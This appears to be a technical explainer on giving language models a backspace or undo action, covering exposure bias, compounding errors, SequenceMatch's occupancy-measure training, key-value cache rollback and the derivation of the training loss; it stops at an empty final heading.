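# Backtracking and backspace actions: how language models can undo bad output while generating

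## Why is it a problem that a language model cannot take back a word?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A standard model can only add to its text, so every word it produces stays, and everything afterwards builds on it. Several research groups have given models an undo action, which is any output that removes text the model has already generated. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) added a backspace, which deletes the last piece of text. Later work added a reset token, which lets a model abandon an unsafe answer and start again. Nearly all the experiments used models with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

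Whether a model needs a backspace action depends on how much damage a permanent mistake does, which depends on how models generate text and how developers train them.

### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, either the likeliest (greedy search) or a random draw that follows the probabilities (sampling), and appends it to the text. The longer text becomes the model's next input. The loop runs until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

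p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the earlier tokens, and no step of the generation loop removes one. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "The capital is Sydney". It can then describe Sydney or contradict itself in the next sentence, but "Sydney" remains part of the input for every later token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this inability to remove tokens as the main structural weakness of the design, since an early local error may spread through the rest of a chain of reasoning.

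### What maximum-likelihood training teaches

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of existing text. At each position in a document, the model receives the text up to that point and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average penalty.

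During training, the preceding text always comes from the document. If the model puts most of its probability on a wrong token, the penalty is large, but the program still supplies the correct text at the next position. During generation, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

Cundy and Ermon point out that text absent from the training data adds nothing to the penalty, so the objective places essentially no constraint on how the model continues such text. A partial text unlike anything in the training data is called an out-of-distribution state. The model may still continue it sensibly, because much of what it has learned carries over to unfamiliar text.

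The same difficulty occurs in robotics. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert from demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, records the situations the expert met and the action taken in each, then trains the learner to predict the action from the situation. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that maximum-likelihood training is behavioural cloning under a particular choice of penalty. The partial text is the situation, the next token is the action, and the source of the training text is the expert. The weakness of this method is that an expert's demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Good drivers rarely leave their lane, for example, so a car trained on recordings of their driving has little data on how to get back into it.

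### How errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of compounding error, the tendency of one mistake to put a learner in unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely. If mistakes had no after-effects, a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations visited by the expert it imitates would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. In the worst case it makes as many as T²ε, because a single early mistake can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step.

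The expected number of mistakes can be well below the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the learner receives the previous correct output during training but its own previous output in use. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula for that example gives about 29 expected mistakes. The bound is 100, and the expected number would be 1 if mistakes had no effect on later predictions.

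The effect of errors depends heavily on whether the learner can recover from them. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total future cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length T when u is small. An undo action plausibly keeps u small for text, since an expert could delete a bad token and carry on. For this bound, however, ε must be the error rate in the states that the learner reaches by itself, so being able to recover helps little if the learner has never practised it. To address this, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again.

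Arora and colleagues tested whether errors compound in a real language model, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it continue to at most 512. As a stand-in for the expert, they used a copy of GPT-2 that they had tuned on the same source. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. Greedy search produced about 61 per cent more error than a process without accumulation would have, and plain sampling about 39 per cent more. This is good evidence that the effect existed in early models, but GPT-2 is too small and too old to show how large it is today.

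### A two-state illustration

Suppose that each token has a 0.01 chance of being wrong and that the model cannot take any token back. The chance that 100 tokens are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.00004. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the two assumptions behind this kind of calculation: the chance of error is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself. Under those assumptions, the chance of an error-free text falls to one half after about 69 tokens. If the chance of error is 0.001 instead, it falls to one half after about 693 tokens.

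Now drop the second assumption. The text is either on track or off track. An on-track text goes off with chance 0.01 per token, and an off-track text returns with chance r per token. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so the share of time on track, s, satisfies 0.01 × s = r × (1 − s). This gives

s = r / (r + 0.01)

The share is 0.98 for r = 0.5 and 0.83 for r = 0.05. The error rate is the same in both cases, but an off-track stretch lasts 2 tokens on average in the first and 20 in the second. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on a real model. They also treat a text as back on track even when the bad stretch is still in it, which would be lenient for an answer containing a false or dangerous statement.

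### Are errors really fatal and independent?

The calculation without recovery has had a long career as an argument that language models must fail at long outputs. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that it treats all tokens alike. They draw on studies in which only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and the surrounding words largely fix the rest. Their replacement formula gives the two groups separate error rates:

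P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here n is the number of tokens and k is the number of key tokens. If a text of 100 tokens has 9 key tokens, each with a 0.01 chance of error, and the others are always correct, the chance of a correct text is 0.91. If all 100 tokens had a 0.01 chance of error, it would be 0.37. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so the formula is plausible but has not been fitted to data. It is consistent with the observation that models write many coherent pages.

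The objection weakens the case for deleting every slip, but it gives less reason to dismiss errors on key tokens. On the same account, a mistake on a key token changes the direction of the text, and the tokens that follow are consistent with the mistake, so the text reads fluently but is wrong.

Theorists have also questioned whether compounding is inherent in behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that performance need not get worse with length under the logarithmic penalty, which language models use. Their main results assume that the range of the total reward is fixed and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that errors can compound when no setting does. In bad cases,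 the squared distance between the model's output distribution and the target grows in proportion to length, even though a much better model was available within the same family. In the worst case, this happens with any objective that only adds up penalties token by token. Exact reproduction of all human text seems a strong assumption for a finite model, though the theorems do not establish how far a particular large model falls short of it.

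Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors are independent and found that, in their task, earlier errors made later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best in that test, the chance of having answered every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after a faulty one.

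When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason in this way, which suggests that the faulty text itself causes part of the problem.

### Training after the first stage

After the initial training, developers train a model further, which can change how it responds to its own errors. Supervised fine-tuning continues maximum-likelihood training on a smaller set of instructions paired with good answers, typically written by people (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, raises the probability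 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without reinforcement learning. It also needs no separate model to score answers, which makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that generated 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct results and proper formatting, and training made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

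A model that learns only from text prepared before training encounters few of the mistakes it makes when generating freely, so it has little chance to learn to recover from them. Training on the model's own output exposes it to those mistakes. The source of the text also matters in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the familiar worst case, in which error grows with the square of the text's length, for a student that learns only from text the teacher wrote. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among recent models whose training included a teacher's judgements of the student's own text.

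### Correcting in words and deleting

Verbal correction is a form of recovery that reinforcement learning has made common. The model writes that something is wrong and continues differently, but the mistaken text stays in place. For example, the DeepSeek model began during its training to interrupt its algebra with "Wait, wait" and work through the problem again. Verbal correction removes much of the reason for the older pessimism about long outputs, and it may be enough for mathematics, where only the final result counts.

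Self-correction is not fully reliable, though. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the rate of successful correction was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Appending the word "Wait" removed most of the gap, so the models were able to correct these errors but had failed to do so. Tsui attributes this failure to fine-tuning data that contain almost no corrections. When errors that the models had made themselves were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

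Reasoning models also have trouble recovering from bad text in their own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Large models could identify a passage about an unrelated question almost perfectly when asked, but they often continued such a passage when it was inserted into their own reasoning. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent. In 28 of 30 failures that the researchers read closely, the 70-billion-parameter model had continued in the style of the irrelevant passage. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but when the inserted reasoning was wrong or fully misdirected, accuracy still reached no more than about half its normal level.

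When models look back at an answer, they seldom change it. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90 per cent of such reflections in eight reasoning models confirmed the earlier answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. Some of these confirmations are harmless, because many first answers were correct. But models also miss errors that they could fix. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting for fuller reflection repaired 69.3 per cent of cases in which self-correction had previously failed.

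An undo action removes faulty text from the input for later tokens, whereas a verbal correction leaves it there, where the model may continue it. Deletion does not fix errors that the model fails to notice, and it discards the record of a failed attempt, which might have helped a later one. The case for deletion is strongest when the text itself is harmful. If a model has written half of a set of instructions for making a poison, an apology in the next sentence leaves the instructions on the page. An undo action can remove them, provided that the user has not already seen them.

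## What does a backspace action change in the way text is generated?

With a backspace action, each choice a language model makes can lengthen or shorten the text. Cundy and Ermon describe this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for making choices in sequence, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

### Texts as states, edits as actions

A state is any partial text, beginning with a special start token. In each state, the model can append any token in the vocabulary, as in ordinary generation, or it can backspace. Each action leads to exactly one next state, so only the model's choice of action is random. A backspace changes nothing if the text contains only the start token, and once the model appends the end token, the state no longer changes. The model's policy, written p(a | s), is the probability it gives to action a in state s.

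Suppose that a model is completing "The capital is" in an answer about Australia, and that each word is one token:

| Step | Text so far | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The capital is | append "Sydney" |
| 1 | The capital is Sydney | backspace |
| 2 | The capital is | append "Canberra" |
| 3 | The capital is Canberra | append the end token |

The text at step 2 is the same as the text at step 0. The policy depends only on the text, so the model has no record of the deletion and gives "Sydney" the same probability both times. If "Sydney" were the most likely next token and a backspace the most likely action after it, a model that always took the most likely action would write and delete "Sydney" forever. A model that samples will eventually draw something else. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.2, the chance that it writes the word twice in a row, with a deletion in between, is 0.04.

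### Why the probability of the finished text is not enough

In ordinary generation, only one series of choices leads to a given text, so the text's probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. With a backspace, the model can reach "The capital is Canberra" directly, after one deletion, after two, and so on. The probability of the finished text is then a sum over infinitely many routes, and some series of choices may never end in a finished text.

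Models with the same sum can also behave differently. For example, one model might always write "Canberra", while another writes "Sydney" a fifth of the time and always deletes it. Both finish with "Canberra" with probability 1, although only the second makes mistakes.

Cundy and Ermon therefore work with the occupancy measure, which gives a weight to every pair of partial text and next action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × p(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

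Here P(sₜ = s) is the chance that the text is s after t actions, and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight and keeps the sum finite. A text that can occur at several steps adds a term for each one. The factor 1 − γ makes all the weights add up to 1. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), an earlier paper on learning from demonstrations, leaves this factor out, so its weights add up to 1/(1 − γ).

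The table below gives the occupancy measure for three versions of the example, with γ = 0.9 and time counted from the end of "The capital is". The last two models write "Sydney" with probability 0.2. The rows for finished texts combine all actions because actions have no effect once a text is finished.

| Text and next action | Never writes "Sydney" | Writes it and cannot delete | Writes it and always deletes |
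|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is → "Canberra" | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| The capital is → "Sydney" | 0 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| The capital is Canberra → end | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.086 |
| The capital is Sydney → end | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| The capital is Sydney → backspace | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Finished with "Canberra" | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.773 |
| Finished with "Sydney" | 0 | 0.162 | 0 |

Without a backspace, "The capital is" occurs only at step 0, so its weight is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The model's choice splits this into 0.08 for "Canberra" and 0.02 for "Sydney". With a backspace, the same text can recur at step 2 with probability 0.2, at step 4 with probability 0.04, and so on. The discounted sum is

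1 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.6561 × 0.04 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.162) ≈ 1.193

The weight of the text is therefore about 0.119, and a fifth of that, 0.024, belongs to "Sydney". Ho and Ermon state that the weight of a text must equal its starting weight plus γ times the total weight of all the pairs that lead to it. As a check, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0215, which is also about 0.119.

The first and last models produce identical finished texts, but their occupancy measures differ. The model that deletes has about 0.045 of its weight on the mistake and its correction. It also finishes later on average, which lowers the weight of the finished text from 0.810 to 0.773.

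The occupancy measure determines the policy. Dividing 0.024 by 0.119 gives the original 0.2, and Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. So if a model's measure matches the data's, the model has the same policy as the data, at least for texts with a nonzero probability of occurring. For documents without backspaces, the data's measure gives a text of n tokens followed by token x a weight of (1 − γ)γⁿ times the probability that a document begins with those n + 1 tokens. SequenceMatch uses a training loss that reduces the distance between the model's measure and the data's.

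### Rolling back the cache

Running a model with a backspace action requires few changes. Cundy and Ermon started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and added a row to its final layer, so that the model scores the backspace alongside the ordinary tokens. The other change is to make the network continue from the shortened text without reprocessing all of it.

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers process each token using information from the tokens before it. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and uses them to process later tokens. Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* explains that adding later tokens never changes these numbers. The program can therefore store them in a key-value cache and compute only the newest token's entries at each step.

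When the model deletes "Sydney", the program drops the last entries from the cache and sets the position counter back by one. The entries for "The capital is" are still correct because the network computed them before "Sydney" was there. Cundy and Ermon describe the overhead as negligible. Generating and deleting bad text still takes time, though. Writing 20 bad tokens takes 20 steps, and removing them with single backspaces takes another 20.

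Deleting from the middle of a text takes more computation than deleting from the end, because the entries after the deleted passage need repair. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entries before the passage stay valid, but the network used the passage to compute every later entry. In the paper's tests, removing only the passage's own entries could fail completely. An exact deletion has to process all the later text again, and the time this took increased 17.6 times as the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues trained a small add-on that replaces the passage's entries with new ones designed to cancel its influence. This was much faster than exact deletion and nearly as accurate on tasks like those in its training, but it is an approximation.

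### Is deletion from the end the only cheap edit?

Cundy and Ermon argue that appending one token and deleting the last n tokens are the only edits that need a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network. After an edit, the network must process everything from the first changed token onwards. If an edit changes only token 40 of a 100-token text, the stored results for the first 39 tokens can be reused, but the network must process the other 61 again. An edit therefore takes little computation only if almost nothing follows the change. Replacing the last n tokens with one new token would also need a single pass, but this only combines a deletion and an append, so it barely weakens the argument.

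The argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which process tokens one after another. A transformer can process the 61 tokens in parallel, which takes the same amount of arithmetic but may not take long. Cundy and Ermon acknowledge this and note that either arithmetic or waiting time may be the bottleneck, depending on the set-up.

Measuring computation per action also makes backspacing look more efficient than it is for old mistakes. To correct token 40 in a 100-token text, the model has to delete 61 tokens, write the replacement and then rewrite the 60 tokens after it. Backspacing is efficient mainly when the model corrects a mistake soon after making it.

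A model can also read its own history of edits instead of the current text. The model in *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) does this, so even a cursor edit in the middle of the text adds only one step to the cache.

Some newer models also lack a cache that the program can simply shorten. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) lists Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 and Kimi-K3 among the hybrid models, which combine attention layers with state-space layers. A state-space layer blends each new token into a fixed-size summary, and the token cannot be removed efficiently afterwards. *SpecLA* (2026) describes the same obstacle in linear-attention models, a related design in which every token updates the same stored object.

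One remedy is to save a copy of the summary after every token, but the copies are large. In one Nemotron-3 model with 120 billion parameters, a copy for a single layer takes 4 MiB, as much as an attention layer's cache for 8,000 tokens. Liou and colleagues save a copy only occasionally and keep the inputs from the most recent tokens, up to 16 in their main tests. The model can then undo a recent token by moving a pointer, as with attention.

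This way of saving copies was designed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model rejects the unsuitable ones. A backspacing model might need to go back past the last saved copy, and the program would then need an older one. Backspacing therefore adds negligible overhead in ordinary transformers but needs extra engineering in hybrids.

### Training on a whole series of edits at once

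In ordinary training, a transformer receives a whole document at once. An attention mask, which sets which positions each token can draw on, hides later tokens from earlier ones. The model then makes a prediction at every position in one pass.

When a model can backspace, its list of actions is no longer the same as its text. Take the actions a, b, backspace, c. After the backspace the text is "a", and after the last action it is "a c". Feeding the list directly into the network would include the deleted b and a backspace symbol, neither of which belongs to the current text. Processing each intermediate text separately would be correct but slow.

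Cundy and Ermon solve this with a conversion procedure that they call Algorithm A. In place of each backspace, it inserts a copy of the token that is now last in the text. It also produces a label for each place, which is the action the model should predict there, together with a mask and a position number. For the four actions above, the result is:

| Place | Input | Position number | Places it can draw on | Current text | Label |
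|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | 0 | 0 | (empty) | a |
| 1 | a | 1 | 0, 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | a b | backspace |
| 3 | a (copy) | 1 | 0, 3 | a | c |
| 4 | c | 2 | 0, 3, 4 | a c | the next action |

The copy is needed because the text "a" occurs twice, with a different next action each time, and each place can hold only one label. The copy has the same position number as the original "a", and the mask hides both the original and the deleted "b" from it. The network therefore computes the same prediction at both places, as it would after rolling back the cache. The backspace is used only as a label, never as an input.

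To build the masks, the procedure tracks the last visible token, which a backspace would delete, and the visible token before it, which a backspace would copy. At a backspace, it hides both tokens, inserts a copy of the earlier one, and moves back to find the next token to copy. This also handles several backspaces in a row. After the sequence a, b, backspace, backspace, the last input is a copy of the start token, and that copy can attend only to itself.

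Although the conversion allows a single pass, SequenceMatch training is slower than maximum-likelihood training. The irregular masks prevent the use of some GPU software specialised for the ordinary mask, the loss takes more computation, and the model has to generate text for training. With Llama 2 and texts of 1,024 tokens, Cundy and Ermon found that each training update took about 3.5 times as long as usual, or 5.4 times as long when they included the time to generate text. They reduced the time spent generating text by storing the generated texts and using each about eight times.

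### Making examples of backspacing

Ordinary documents contain no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon create examples for the model to learn from. At each position, with a small probability η, they insert a mistake, which is a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, then add a backspace and continue with the original text. For example, "The capital is Canberra" might become "The capital is", "umbrella", backspace, "Canberra".

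If the label just before the planted token were "umbrella", the model would learn to write random words. Cundy and Ermon therefore keep "Canberra" as the label there, as if the model had chosen the right word and something outside it had replaced it with "umbrella". The label after "umbrella" is a backspace. Diab also plants wrong tokens but gives the model no label just before them, so it doesn't learn to write them. For overlong documents, Cundy and Ermon similarly keep the original next token as the label, while the process forces an end token.

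This method biases the learned policy. During training, a random token replaces the chosen one with probability η, so with η = 0.02, a 1,000-token document contains about 20 planted mistakes. During generation, the model always gets the token it chose, so a policy that suits training may not suit generation. Cundy and Ermon accept the bias because their models performed better when trained with planted mistakes than without them.

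A rough calculation shows that the model is biased towards deleting rare tokens, even though they may be correct when it generates text. Assume a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, η = 0.02 and a model that imitates the altered documents exactly. The chance that a particular token appears at a given point as a planted mistake is 0.02/32,000, or about 0.0000006. If genuine documents have that token there one time in a million, about 39 per cent of its appearances in training are planted, so the model learns to delete it 39 per cent of the time.

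The opposite problem arises with plausible mistakes. If 1 per cent of the genuine documents wrongly have "Sydney" after "The capital is", fewer than one in 10,000 appearances of "Sydney" in that position are planted mistakes. A model that imitates these documents would almost never delete it. The SequenceMatch loss also uses text that the model generates itself, so the actual effect on the policy may differ from the one calculated here.

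## How does occupancy matching teach a model to return to familiar text?

SequenceMatch trains a model to bring its occupancy measure closer to that of the data. The occupancy measure is how often each pair of partial text and next action occurs, with later steps given less weight. SequenceMatch compares the model's measure with the data's using a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Imperfect models rank differently under different divergences. Every trained model is imperfect, so the choice of divergence affects what a model does after it writes something unlike its training data.

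### One error rate, several divergences

Cundy and Ermon motivate their choice with a simple chain. Suppose the data contain only one text, a correct one of 100 tokens, and a model picks a wrong token with probability 0.01 at each step. The model then writes the correct text with probability q = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 and a faulty one with probability 0.634.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model is the average of log(data probability / model probability) over texts drawn from the data. Here it equals −log q, or 1.005. Maximum-likelihood training minimises this divergence. If the data and model swap roles, the divergence is infinite, because the model produces texts that have zero probability under the data.

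The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages a squared relative difference instead. Its value depends on which distribution supplies the average, and Cundy and Ermon's main text and appendix define it in opposite directions. The appendix averages over the model, which gives

q × (1/q − 1)² + (1 − q) × (0 − 1)² = (1 − q)/q ≈ 1.73

The second term comes from the faulty texts. The formula in the main text averages over the data, which contain no faulty texts, so it gives only (1 − q)² ≈ 0.40. Under the usual convention for that direction, any text that is impossible under the data makes the divergence infinite.

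For training, Cundy and Ermon compare the data with an equal mixture of data and model output. The correct text has probability (1 + q)/2 under this mixture, and the χ² divergence becomes (1 − q)/(1 + q) ≈ 0.46. The direction of the comparison also no longer matters, because comparing the model with the mixture gives the same number.

| Length of text | Chance of a correct text, q | KL, data to model | χ² averaged over the model | χ² of the data against the even mixture |
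|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.904 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 100 tokens | 0.366 | 1.005 | 1.73 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.00004 | 10.05 | about 23,000 | 0.9999 |

The KL divergence grows in proportion to the length of the text. The χ² divergence averaged over the model grows exponentially, because it divides by the probability of a correct text, which shrinks with length. The mixture version never exceeds 1, which keeps training stable, but it barely changes when a model that is far from the data improves. At 1,000 tokens, lowering the error rate from 0.01 to 0.009 reduces the KL divergence by about 1 and the mixture version by less than 0.0002. Occupancy measures reduce this problem because they also count the early partial texts, most of which are still correct.

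None of these numbers depends on what the model does after its first mistake. A model that continues sensibly scores the same as one that produces gibberish, since neither text occurs in the data. Deviations matter less with real data than in this chain, because real data contain many different continuations.

### What a deletion does to the divergence

In the earlier example, a model completes "The capital is" in an answer about Australia, and the data always continue with "Canberra". Two models each write "Sydney" with probability 0.2, but only the second can delete it, and it always does. With γ = 0.9, deleting "Sydney" raises the share of occupancy weight on pairs that occur in the data from 80 to 95.5 per cent.

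| Divergence between occupancy measures | Cannot delete "Sydney" | Always deletes "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| KL, data to model | 0.223 | 0.046 |
| χ² averaged over the model | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| χ² of the data against the even mixture | 0.111 | 0.023 |

All three divergences are lower for the model that deletes, but they don't reach zero, because the mistake and its removal still take up weight that lies elsewhere in the data. The size of the remaining gap depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the KL divergence falls to 0.005 for the deleting model but stays at 0.223 for the other.

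*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) splits this KL divergence into two parts. The first compares which texts the data and the model visit. The second compares their next actions in the texts that the data visit. Maximum likelihood addresses the second part. In the example, the second part is 0.022 for both models, since both write "Sydney" a fifth of the time after "The capital is". The whole difference between their divergences comes from the first part, which is 0.201 for the model that cannot delete and 0.024 for the one that can.

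For a model that only appends, the first part adds no information, because the model's earlier token choices fully determine which texts it visits. The total is always 1/(1 − γ) times the second part, so here it is 10 × 0.0223 = 0.223. A backspace breaks this relation, because two models can then make the same mistakes but visit different texts.

### From a critic to a single network

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so a program cannot compute these divergences directly. It can estimate them with a critic, a function r(s, a) that assigns a score to each pair of text and action. The critic's scores should be high on pairs from the data and low on pairs from the model. The divergence is the largest separation that any critic achieves:

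d = max over r of { E_data[φ(r)] − E_model[r] }

Here E stands for an average over an occupancy measure. The function φ limits how far high scores on the data can increase the total, and each φ gives a different divergence. The χ² divergence, in the direction used in the paper's main text, has φ(x) = x − x²/4. The KL divergence from data to model has φ(x) = 1 + log x. Cundy and Ermon's KL version uses φ(x) = −e⁻ˣ. They present it as the divergence from data to model, but in this formula it gives the divergence from model to data, apart from a constant. Both averages can be estimated from samples alone.

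Training then minimizes d. Cundy and Ermon also subtract from d the model's entropy multiplied by α. Entropy is the average of −log p(a | s) and measures how random the model's choices are. This term gives the next steps a simple solution, but it also makes the best model slightly more random than the data whenever α is above zero.

The most direct method trains two networks in turn, as Ho and Ermon did. One network, the critic, learns to score text, and the other learns to produce text that the critic scores highly. For a language model, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes sampling answers, splitting them into pairs of text and next token, training the critic on the pairs, turning its output into rewards and updating the model by reinforcement learning. Such training is often unstable. Wulfmeier and colleagues stabilised it for T5, a family of Google models,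 by starting from a model already trained with maximum likelihood, but found it very hard to stabilise for PaLM 2, a later Google family.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) showed how to train one network instead of two, and SequenceMatch adapts the method to text. The original problem is to find the model that does best against whichever critic is worst for it. The derivation begins by swapping the order of the two searches, fixing a critic first and then finding the best model for it. A minimax theorem allows this swap because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the critic. Cundy and Ermon extend the argument to the infinite set of possible texts.

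With the critic fixed, finding the best model is a standard problem in reinforcement learning: maximise the total discounted score plus entropy. The solution uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is its immediate score plus the discounted value of the text s′ that it leads to. With α = 1,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

An action with a poor immediate score, such as a backspace after a mistake, can therefore have a high Q-value if it leads to good text.

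Garg and colleagues reverse the first equation to compute the scores from any set of Q-values, as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Each set of scores corresponds to exactly one set of Q-values. The Q-values therefore determine both the critic and the best model for that critic, so the program can search over Q-values alone.

A language model's final layer produces a score called a logit, ℓ(a | s), for each possible action, and converts the logits into probabilities with the same formula as above. Cundy and Ermon treat the logits as Q-values, so they don't need a separate critic network.

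Under this reading, the overall level of the logits matters, although maximum likelihood ignores it. Adding 5 to every logit for a text s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it raises V(s) by 5 and so lowers the implied score of the action that led to that text by 5γ. Cundy and Ermon add the output of a small two-layer network to the logits, which plausibly helps the model set their overall level.

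### The telescoping sum

One obstacle remains, because the objective still contains an average over the model's own behaviour. Substituting the formulas for r and p gives

r(s, a) − log p(a | s) = V(s) − γV(s′)

Along a text that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the right-hand side is

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + … = V(s₀)

Each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the starting text survives. The model's average score plus its entropy therefore equals (1 − γ)V(s₀), and the problem becomes

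maximise E_data[φ(ℓ(a | s) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)V(s₀)

The sum equals V(s₀) for any series of edits from the same start, regardless of what produced the edits. Garg and colleagues use this to estimate V(s₀) from later states, because the network overfitted the starting states when they used those alone. Spreading the estimate over later states made training more stable, and it worked best when half of these states came from the expert and half from the learner.

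### The loss, term by term

SequenceMatch follows the same recipe. Write r(s, a) for the implied score ℓ(a | s) − γV(s′). For a data text with states sᵢ and actions aᵢ, and a generated text with states uⱼ, training maximises

J = (1/α) Σᵢ γⁱ φ(α r(sᵢ, aᵢ)) − ½ Σᵢ γⁱ [V(sᵢ) − γV(sᵢ₊₁)] − ½ Σⱼ γʲ [V(uⱼ) − γV(uⱼ₊₁)] + end terms

The first sum raises the logit of the action in the data, relative to the value of the text it leads to. The function φ determines how strongly the loss resists extreme scores. The second and third sums are the two halves of the estimate of V(s₀). Because V(s) combines all the logits in a text, lowering V(s) lowers the logits of the alternatives to the data's action.

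The end terms account for finished texts, which contribute to the occupancy measure at infinitely many later steps. Those contributions form a geometric series, which Cundy and Ermon add up exactly. If the data text finishes after N steps and the generated text after M, the end terms are

[γᴺ / (α(1 − γ))] φ(α(1 − γ)V(s_N)) − ½ γᴺ V(s_N) − ½ γᴹ V(u_M)

With the end terms included, the sum over a complete generated text equals half of V(u₀), whatever the text contains. Garg and colleagues drew individual steps at random, so their sums cancelled only on average, but the cancellation is exact for whole texts weighted as in this formula. A generated text full of mistakes therefore has the same effect on this part of the loss as a perfect one with the same beginning. The model can learn from the generated text only through a further penalty, which comes from the mixture divergence.

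### How close is this to maximum likelihood?

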